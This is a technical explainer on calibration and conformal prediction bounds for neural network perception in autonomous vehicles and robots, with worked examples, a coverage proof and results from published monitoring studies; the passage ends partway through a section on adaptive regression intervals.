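# Confidence bounds on neural network predictions in safety-critical autonomous systems: what they guarantee and what they do not

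## Why is a network's own confidence not enough?

A confidence bound on a neural network's prediction is a stated upper limit on how often the prediction is wrong. Engineers want such bounds for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots because these machines contain learned components, such as a car's traffic-sign reader or pedestrian detector. Learned components are usually neural networks, and their behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification. Nobody can check them line by line against a specification, so the case for trusting them rests largely on statistics. One statistical method is conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single answer with a set of labels, or a range of values, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability.

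Most classifiers already output a number that looks like a bound of this kind. For example, as a car nears a crossing, the network behind its camera might output "no pedestrian, 99%". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if the network is not confident. For this to work, the network must, at a minimum, be right on 99 of every 100 occasions when it outputs 99%, on the present road and in the present weather, not just on the images its designers used for testing. Even then, a car that makes a hundred such judgements on a trip gets one wrong per trip on average, so safety also depends on what the car does after an error.

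### The softmax output

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the label with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. If the logits for "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 30" are 7, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, because the exponential turns a moderate lead into near certainty. The values also add up to one for any image, so even a picture of an advertising poster gets a full set of probabilities over traffic signs.

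Nothing in the formula ensures that a network reporting 0.991 is right 99.1% of the time. Only training can make confidence match accuracy, and training can also make the match worse. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence in them, which tends to raise its confidence on new examples as well. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less reliable and its loss on the same images rose.

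A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that this estimate is biased, tends to overstate the true error and depends on a chosen number of bins, so small differences in ECE between methods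 deserve little weight.

Guo and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, while the 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to show that any of these causes it.

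### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Guo and colleagues also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ to minimise the loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on. With $T = 2$, the logits 7, 2 and 1 become 3.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "stop" falls from 0.99 to 0.88. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. However, the method assumes that the examples used to fit $T$ come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive later.

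Other methods average the predictions of many networks. An ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data, and its output is the average of theirs. The members mostly agree where the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree elsewhere, which makes the average less confident. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and average over those that are plausible given the data. The exact average is infeasible to compute for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference learns a spread of values for each weight instead of a single value. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages over many passes. All these methods need extra computing time, which is scarce on board a vehicle. An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation and storage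 of one.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made a large early comparison of these methods under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit or calibrate a model and the data it receives in operation. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), and computed each method's ECE on all 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile below is the ECE that a method exceeded on a quarter of those versions.

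| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped on these images, but its benefit shrank as the corruption grew. On advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction. Every method got worse as the shift increased, but ensembles held up best overall, and five members gave most of the gain. Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on images that were not digits, and most of the methods still gave high confidence.

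### Measurements from 2025

Those networks are now old, and not all of their successors are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image classifiers with three from about 2022 and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer three, was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 9.4%; the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively. The general pattern held when the researchers changed the number of bins and the measure of calibration, so the known faults of ECE probably do not explain it.

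On ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of images gathered by the original protocol, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older networks but unexpectedly fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift in the data raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a network that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated. The two errors cancel by chance, and temperature scaling can undo the benefit. For EVA, another of the newer networks, scaling on clean images left the ECE under the most severe corruption 3.4 points higher than it would have been without scaling. An engineer who corrects the confidence on clean data may therefore make calibration worse in conditions such as fog.

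The advantage also did not carry over to specialised images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose along with classification error, even for the newer designs. They suspect that the newer networks were robust on ImageNet because they had been trained on vast amounts of similar data. A carmaker that adapts a ready-made network to its own cameras may be closer to the skin-lesion case, though neither experiment used driving data.

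Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital scanner or a wildlife camera in a new place. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, with and without shift, and ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members. For a single model, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the examples used to fit a correction to its confidence improved calibration under shift, but often worsened it on ordinary data. For ensembles, adding these pictures often made calibration worse. The right correction depends on how far operating conditions will differ from the test data, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

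### A probability, an interval and a set

With better calibration, a vehicle would still have no guarantee. "99% confident" can refer to at least three different quantities, and people often confuse them.

A calibrated probability describes the accuracy of the group of predictions that share it. If a calibrated sign reader outputs 0.99 on 10,000 images, it is wrong on about 100 of them. A classifier can be calibrated without being useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of a label. If 1% of camera frames contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs "no pedestrian, 99%" for every frame is perfectly calibrated but misses every pedestrian.

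A confidence interval for an error rate describes the network's average performance. Suppose the sign reader makes 20 errors on 2,000 independently chosen test images. Its observed error rate is 1%, and the usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56% to 1.44%. The 95% means that if engineers repeated the test many times with fresh images, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true error rate. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, stress that nobody knows this true rate and that designers have only an estimate from before deployment. More testing narrows the interval, but it is still the same for a clean sign at noon and a muddy one at dusk.

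A prediction set concerns one new case. It is a set of labels, given in place of a single prediction, that is meant to contain the true one. For the clean sign it might be {limit 60} and for the muddy one {limit 60, limit 80}. The probability that the set contains the truth is its coverage, and the engineer chooses in advance the miss rate $\alpha$, an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a new input $X$ with true label $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$, the requirement is

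$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, on average at most 50 of the sets for 1,000 new signs omit the true label. A set that lists every sign in the highway code trivially meets this requirement, just as the constant detector is calibrated, so a useful method must also keep its sets small.

Conformal prediction builds such prediction sets using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out from training. Engineers measure how badly the true label fits each input according to the network, then use those measurements to set the cut-off for new cases. Despite the calibration set's name, the method neither needs nor produces calibrated probabilities. An overconfident network can still yield sets with the chosen coverage, because the cut-off comes from how the network behaved on examples whose answers are known. This coverage depends on an assumption about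 how those examples relate to the new case.

### Exchangeability

The assumption is that the calibration examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and the new example $Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution.

A shuffled deck of cards shows what follows from the assumption. If you deal ten cards from a shuffled deck numbered 1 to 52, the tenth is the highest with probability exactly 1/10, because the highest card is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. You don't need to know which numbers are in the deck. The same reasoning applies to the misfit scores of nine calibration examples and one new example. The new score exceeds the other nine with probability at most 1/10, whatever the network and the distribution of the images.

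Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one source. Such draws are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, which is the same in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because a card that has been dealt cannot come up again.

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because some orders are more likely than others. As a car closes on a lorry, the lorry is largest in the last of ten camera frames almost every time, whereas in a random order it would be largest in the last frame one time in ten. If the car is also driving into fog, the misfit scores may climb from frame to frame, and the newest score may be the highest far more often than the 1/10 rule allows. Engineers can restore exchangeability in their calibration data by picking one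 random frame from each of many separate drives made under the same conditions, but the car has to act on every frame in the order it arrives.

### Origins of conformal prediction

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. It needed a lot of computation because it retrained the model for each new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the inductive form, now often called split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and sets the threshold on separate data. This made the method practical for neural networks, which are slow to train.

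Research on assured autonomy, which seeks evidence that a self-operating machine will behave acceptably, adopted the method around 2020. Boursinos and Koutsoukos applied it in a series of papers from that year. In 2021 they applied it to a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic signs, with a run-time monitor that raises an alarm when a prediction set contains more than one label. They objected that earlier confidence measures made it hard for a designer to choose a confidence level to suit the application and be sure that the error rate would stay below a limit.

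## How is a bound computed for a classifier?

Split conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which is high when the network's output indicates that the label $y$ fits the input $x$ badly. A common choice is one minus the softmax probability of the label. If a sign classifier gives "limit 60" a probability of 0.8 and "limit 80" a probability of 0.15, their scores are 0.2 and 0.85.

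### Split conformal prediction step by step

Once an engineer has labelled examples and a chosen miss rate $\alpha$, the method has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the examples and hold out the other $n$ as the calibration set.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score of its true label, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
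4. For a new input $X$, keep every label that scores no higher than the threshold: $C(X) = \{y : s(X, y) \leq \hat{q}\}$.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new image contains every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.3. A clean sign with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of one label, and a muddy sign with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets a set of two. If a branch covers half the sign and no label reaches 0.3, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

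A small $\alpha$ needs a large calibration set. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.005$, $k$ is 100, but there is no 100th score, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label. The threshold is finite only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 99 for a miss rate of 1% and 9,999 for a miss rate of one in ten thousand. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 calibration images as a typical number.

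The calibration examples must also be ones that were not used to train the network. A network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on training examples would be too low. The threshold would then be too low, and the sets would leave out the true class more often than the engineer intended.

### Proof of coverage

Let $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ be the score of the new example's true label. This score is unknown in operation, but the proof doesn't require its value. Neither the calibration examples nor the new one influenced the training, so $s$ is a fixed function, and if the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Then $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores.

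The prediction set contains the true label exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score. This is the same as saying that $S_{n+1}$ is one of the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores:

- If its rank is $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest of them.
- If its rank is higher than $k$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the threshold.

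Since all $n+1$ ranks are equally likely,

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) = \frac{k}{n+1} \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the prediction set contains the true label for 90 of the 100 possible ranks, so coverage is exactly 90%. In general, rounding up raises coverage above the target by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties between scores can raise coverage further but cannot lower it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the coverage guarantee, with ties included, for any distribution of the data, any network and any number of calibration examples. The coverage probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new inputs.

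An equivalent form of the rule gives each candidate label a p-value:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \geq s(X, y)\}}{n+1}$$

The p-value $p(y)$ is the share of examples, counting the new one, that fit at least as badly as the new input would with label $y$. The prediction set contains every label with $p(y) > \alpha$. In the example with $n = 99$, a label that scores no higher than the threshold has at least ten calibration scores as high as its own, so its p-value is at least 11/100 and it stays in the set. A label above the threshold has at most nine, so its p-value is at most 10/100 and it drops out. This form is useful because each p-value is the miss rate at which its label leaves the set.

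The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. A bad network gives high scores to many true labels, which raises the threshold and lets more labels into every set. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the score is random noise. The set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the true label with the chosen probability. For a sign reader with 43 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, that means about 39 labels per image, so the guarantee holds but the set provides almost no information about the sign.

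### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction cannot train the network on the examples that set the threshold, which leaves fewer labelled examples for training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every example both to train the network and to set the threshold. For each candidate label $y$, it adds the new input with that label to the $n$ labelled examples, retrains the model on all $n+1$, and computes all $n+1$ scores with the retrained model. It keeps $y$ if the new example's score is no higher than the $k$-th smallest of the others. When $y$ is the true label, the new example was used in training in the same way as the others, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. This requires a training procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the examples.

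Full conformal prediction retrains the model once for every candidate label of every new input, which means a thousand retrainings per photograph for ImageNet's thousand classes. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) reduced the computation by keeping a large pretrained network fixed and refitting only a linear classifier on top of it. Even so, they estimated that fitting the classifier by ordinary gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They replaced gradient descent with a formula that updates an existing classifier when one example is added, which cut the time to about 0.33 seconds.

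Discarding unlikely labels beforehand then cut the computation time to about 30 milliseconds. The pretrained network, CLIP, can compare a photograph with a written description of each class. A conformal predictor based on these comparisons takes little compute and removes most labels at a miss rate of 0.5%. Full conformal prediction filters the rest at a miss rate of 9.5%. The final set omits the true label only if at least one of the two stages does, so its miss rate is at most the sum, 10%.

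The faster full method improved modestly on split conformal prediction across 11 image collections, with an average of 16 labelled images per class and a 90% coverage target. Both methods averaged 90.7% coverage. The full method returned a single label for 68.1% of images, compared with 64.0% for the split method, but its sets were slightly larger on average, at 2.3 labels compared with 2.2. Its coverage varied less between calibration samples, reaching at least 89.5% in 81.8% of runs, compared with 77.1% for the split method.

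Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that their fast update is an approximation, so the coverage theorem does not strictly apply to it. With only four labelled images per class, average coverage fell to 88.2%. A slower version that recomputed the classifier for every candidate had about the same coverage, 88.3%, and they leave the cause to future work. Their timings come from a data-centre graphics processor, and 30 milliseconds is roughly the time between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. A carmaker with many thousands of labelled images can spare some for calibration, so it has less to gain from the full method.

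### Choosing a score

Every score gives the same coverage guarantee, but the choice of score determines how large the sets are and which inputs they tend to miss. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, using one minus the softmax probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but the sets tend to cover easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. This score applies the same probability cut-off to every image, and on a hard image the network spreads its probability over many labels, so the true label may fall below the cut-off.

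Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed a score called adaptive prediction sets (APS) in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). It adds up the probabilities of all labels that the network ranks above the candidate, plus a random fraction of the candidate's own:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' : \, p_{y'} > p_y} p_{y'} + u \, p_y, \qquad u \text{ uniform between 0 and 1.}$$

For a hard image with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and with $u$ set to 0.5, the scores are 0.25, 0.65, 0.875 and 0.975, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three labels. For an easy image with probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the scores are 0.485, 0.98 and 0.995, so the same threshold keeps only one. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, APS would give the smallest sets that reach the target for every input, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. The random fraction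 $u$ breaks ties and brings coverage close to the target. In tests on three datasets in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023), APS left out the true label between 9.98% and 10.01% of the time, compared with between 7.4% and 9.8% for the simpler probability score.

In practice, a classifier's probabilities are not exactly right, and with a thousand classes the sum can rise slowly through hundreds of labels with tiny probabilities. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates, Jordan and Malik found that, at a 90% target, APS sets with more than 100 labels contained the true label 97% of the time. APS therefore covered hard images too often and easy ones too rarely, the reverse of the fault it was meant to correct. Their regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty that grows with the number of labels in the set, and a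 light penalty gave more even coverage than APS. Both scores require sorting the labels, which takes time. When Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu switched from the probability score to APS, the time per ImageNet photograph rose from about 30 to about 220 milliseconds.

Another kind of score measures how close the input is to known examples, without using the softmax. Comparing raw images pixel by pixel is slow and captures little of their content, so these scores usually use distances between embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network computes from an input, such as the activations of its second-to-last layer. If the network has learned useful features, two photographs of the same sign have similar embeddings even when the lighting differs.

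### A monitor that accepts or rejects

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, built a run-time monitor on scores of this kind. The monitor computes a prediction set for each input and gives one of three outputs:

- **Accept**, if the set contains exactly one label.
- **Reject**, if it contains several. The monitor raises an alarm, and the design assumes that a person intervenes.
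- **No label fits**, if the set is empty. This is also an alarm, but it may mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data, so the system may need to respond differently.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos remark that a safety-critical system would ideally use a miss rate of zero, but every prediction set would then contain every label. The engineer therefore has to accept some errors to limit the number of alarms. The miss rate applies to all inputs together, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher.

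Later in 2020, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network specifically to produce useful distances. A triplet network consists of three copies of one network with shared weights. Each training step uses an anchor example, a positive example from the same class and a negative example from another class. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings, the loss is

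$$L = \max\big(d(\text{anchor}, \text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor}, \text{negative}) + m, \; 0\big).$$

The loss is zero once the negative is at least the margin $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive is. Most random triplets soon satisfy this condition, and the network then learns nothing more from them. The researchers therefore searched for hard triplets, in which the positive was far from the anchor and the negative was closer.

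They used three scores for a candidate label $y$:

- **k-nearest neighbours:** the number of the $k$ closest training examples that have a label other than $y$.
- **One nearest neighbour:** the distance to the closest training example with label $y$, divided by the distance to the closest with any other label.
- **Nearest centroid:** the distance to the average embedding of class $y$, divided by the distance to the closest average of another class. This needs only one stored point per class.

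If the nearest "limit 60" sign is at distance 1 and the nearest other sign is at distance 4, the one-nearest-neighbour score for "limit 60" is 0.25.

### Results for a wall-following robot

The triplet experiments used data from SCITOS-G5, a mobile robot that follows the walls of a room using 24 ultrasound sensors. The dataset has 5,456 readings, each labelled with one of four actions: move forward, turn sharply right, turn slightly right or turn slightly left. The experiments used about 3,928 readings for training, 982 for calibration and 546 for testing. The robot took nine readings a second, and readings so close in time may not be exchangeable.

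A k-nearest-neighbour classifier on the triplet embeddings chose the right action for 91.2% of test readings, against 88.5% for an ordinary softmax classifier of the same design. The table compares the monitor's results on the triplet embeddings with its results on the softmax classifier's embeddings. Each pair of figures gives the share of errors, then the share of multi-label sets. The fitted $\alpha$ is the smallest miss rate at which no calibration example received a multi-label set.

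| Embedding | Score | Errors / multi-label sets, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Errors / multi-label sets, $\alpha = 0.05$ | Fitted $\alpha$ | Errors at fitted $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | k-nearest neighbours | 0% / 100% | 4% / 11.9% | 0.089 | 9.3% |
| Triplet | One nearest neighbour | 0.2% / 44.3% | 2.4% / 13.2% | 0.087 | 6.8% |
| Triplet | Nearest centroid | 0.9% / 50.4% | 5.8% / 9% | 0.092 | 8.8% |
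| Classifier | k-nearest neighbours | 0% / 100% | 1.5% / 39.7% | 0.095 | 10.2% |
| Classifier | One nearest neighbour | 1.4% / 33.9% | 2.5% / 22.2% | 0.080 | 7.9% |
| Classifier | Nearest centroid | 1.6% / 75.3% | 1.6% / 69% | 0.201 | 19.4% |

With the triplet network and the k-nearest-neighbour score, a target miss rate of 1% produced no errors, but every set contained several actions, so the monitor would have rejected every input. This probably happened because the score can take only whole-number values from 0 to $k$. A candidate label that none of the neighbours share gets the maximum score, $k$, and so does a calibration example whose neighbours all have labels different from its own. If such examples make up more than 1% of the calibration set, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.01$ is $k$, and every label passes for every input. The effect of changing $\alpha$ can be abrupt. In a later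 test of one version of the monitor on voice recordings, 100% of the sets contained several labels at $\alpha = 0.01$, but only 7.3% did at $\alpha = 0.02$.

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 cut the multi-label sets to 11.9%. At nine readings a second, that is still about one alarm per second.

At the fitted $\alpha$ of 0.089 the multi-label alarms stop, but the bound is then about equal to the classifier's test error of 8.8%. This is because a set with at most one label cannot contain the truth more often than the best single guess is right. Here the label with the lowest score is the one most neighbours share, which is what a k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts. A monitor that never returns more than one label must therefore miss the true label about as often as the classifier errs. The observed error rate at this setting was 9.3%, so the robot would choose wrong actions about as often as it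 would without the monitor.

### Results for traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, from which Boursinos and Koutsoukos used 26,640 images in 43 classes, was an easier test. In their January 2020 experiments, the classifier was right on 96.5% of test images. With the k-nearest-neighbour score, setting the miss rate to 1% gave 1.1% errors and 3.5% multi-label sets, and setting it to 2% gave 2% errors and 0.2% multi-label sets. A score based on the gap between softmax probabilities gave about twice as many multi-label sets at 1%, and temperature scaling did not reduce them. The score of one minus softmax performed so poorly that they left it out of their results.

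In 2021 Boursinos and Koutsoukos repeated the test with a different network design and added a siamese network, which learns distances from pairs of examples instead of triplets. They illustrate the trade-off between errors and alarms with a photograph of a 60 km/h sign. For $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.004, the set contained 50, 60 and 80 km/h. From 0.004 to 0.006 it contained 50 and 60, and from 0.006 to 0.0124 only 60. Above that, the last label presumably drops out too, so a monitor with $\alpha$ set to 0.02 would raise a "no label fits" alarm for a sign it could have classified correctly.

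| Embedding | Score | Errors, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Multi-label sets, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Fitted $\alpha$ | Errors at fitted $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | k-nearest neighbours | 1.5% | 9.3% | 0.040 | 4.8% |
| Triplet | One nearest neighbour | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0.031 | 3.8% |
| Triplet | Nearest centroid | 1.5% | 22.6% | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Siamese | k-nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 7.4% | 0.031 | 3.1% |
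| Siamese | One nearest neighbour | 0.8% | 9.5% | 0.035 | 3.3% |
| Siamese | Nearest centroid | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.038 | 3.8% |
| Classifier | k-nearest neighbours | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| Classifier | One nearest neighbour | 1.0% | 0% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Classifier | Nearest centroid | 0.9% | 71.8% | 0.182 | 19.4% |

The ordinary classifier's embeddings gave the best results, ahead of the networks that Boursinos and Koutsoukos had trained to learn distances. Learning distances helped only with the nearest-centroid score, where the siamese network cut the share of multi-label sets from 71.8% to 8.7%. That improvement could still matter on board a vehicle, because the nearest-centroid score needed about 38 megabytes of memory and less than a millisecond per image, while the one-nearest-neighbour score needed 1.4 gigabytes and more than 20 milliseconds.

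The ordinary classifier's results with one nearest neighbour also show that a higher miss rate can cause more alarms. When $\alpha$ rose from 0.003 to 0.02, errors rose from 0.3% to 2.1%, although no test image had a multi-label set at either value. Raising $\alpha$ can only remove labels from a set, so it cannot turn a correct single label into a wrong one. The extra 1.8% of images must therefore have lost their only label, leaving an empty set. The errors in these tables evidently include empty sets, for which the monitor raises an alarm. The tables do not list empty sets separately, so the share of multi-label sets understates how often the monitor would interrupt the system.

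The alarm rate also depends heavily on how the network was built. Boursinos and Koutsoukos studied the robot again in 2021, using embeddings of 8 numbers instead of 16. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the triplet network with the nearest-centroid score gave multi-label sets for 96.2% of readings, up from 50.4%. Errors stayed below 1% in both studies.

### Do the observed errors support the bound?

The coverage theorem holds for a miss rate that the engineer fixes in advance. The fitted $\alpha$ doesn't meet this condition, because the researchers chose it using the calibration data. The test error exceeded the fitted $\alpha$ in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and score in the January 2020 experiments, but in only two of six in the triplet experiments on the robot. These comparisons share test data, so they are weak evidence of a bias in either direction. An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing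 $\alpha$ on a third set of examples and using the calibration set only to compute the threshold.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos build their prediction sets from p-values, computing each as the share of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate label's, without adding one to the count and to $n$. This makes the p-values slightly too small, so the sets omit the true label slightly too often. The excess error rate is at most about $1/(n+1)$, or 0.1 percentage points with 982 calibration examples. That matters little at $\alpha = 0.05$ but is a tenth of the allowed error rate at $\alpha = 0.01$.

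Some observed error rates exceed $\alpha$ by more than this. On the robot, the nearest-centroid score with the classifier's embeddings gave 1.6% errors at $\alpha = 0.01$, or about nine errors in 546 test readings. A true miss rate of 1% would give 5.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so nine is within the range of chance. So is the 5.8% at $\alpha = 0.05$, which is about 32 errors where 27 were expected, with a standard deviation of 5. However, the test is too small to confirm the bound closely. A true miss rate of 1.5% at $\alpha = 0.01$ would give about eight errors on average, which is hard to distinguish from 5.5.

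Chance is a weaker explanation for the triplet network's results on traffic signs. At $\alpha = 0.01$, all three scores gave 1.4% or 1.5% errors. That is 37 to 40 errors on about 2,664 test images where 27 were expected, an excess of 2.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. The triplet network also exceeded the limit on voice recordings, with 1.5% to 2.1% errors. Part of the excess may come from an unlucky calibration set, which would affect all three scores at once. Another possible cause is reuse of the held-out examples, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe as serving for "calibration and/or validation". If these examples also helped to decide when to stop training or which design to keep, the network was no longer independent of them and would give them scores that are slightly too low.

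## How is a bound computed for a regressor or an object detector?

A regressor predicts a number, such as the distance to an obstacle. Split conformal prediction works for a regressor as it does for a classifier, except that the candidates are all possible values instead of a list of labels. The result is usually a prediction interval, a range of values meant to contain the true one.

### Absolute errors and one-sided bounds

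The simplest nonconformity score for a regressor $\hat{f}$ is the absolute residual, $s(x, y) = |y - \hat{f}(x)|$. The values of $y$ that score at most the threshold $\hat{q}$ form the interval from $\hat{f}(x) - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{f}(x) + \hat{q}$.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and engineers have 199 calibration images with distances measured by laser. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is $200 \times 0.95 = 190$, so the half-width of the interval is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 40 metres becomes an interval from 38.2 to 41.8 metres. If the examples are exchangeable, the interval contains the true distance with probability at least 95%, by the same rank argument as for labels.

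Overestimating the distance may make a car brake too late, while underestimating it only makes the car brake early. If only overestimates are dangerous, a better score is the signed error $s(x, y) = \hat{f}(x) - y$. The lower bound on the true distance is then $\hat{f}(x) - \hat{q}$. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the one-sided margin is about 1.64 metres, compared with 1.96 metres for the two-sided interval. The two-sided guarantee also limits only the total miss rate, so all 5% could be overestimates.

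### Intervals that adapt to the input

An interval of constant width is too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out that a vehicle's perception error often depends on its state, for example because motion blur increases with speed.

Suppose half of all obstacles are near and half are far, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for near obstacles and 2 metres for far ones. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the constant half-width is about 3.3 metres. This covers practically all near obstacles, for which 1 metre would have been enough, but only 90% of far ones, so average coverage is the intended 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the result that no method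 can guarantee useful coverage for every input without further assumptions. A better score can still reduce the imbalance.

One remedy is to divide the error by an estimate $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ of its usual size for inputs like $x$:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{|y - \hat{f}(x)|}{\hat{\sigma}(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \big[\hat{f}(x) - \hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}(x), \; \hat{f}(x) + \hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}(x)\big].$$

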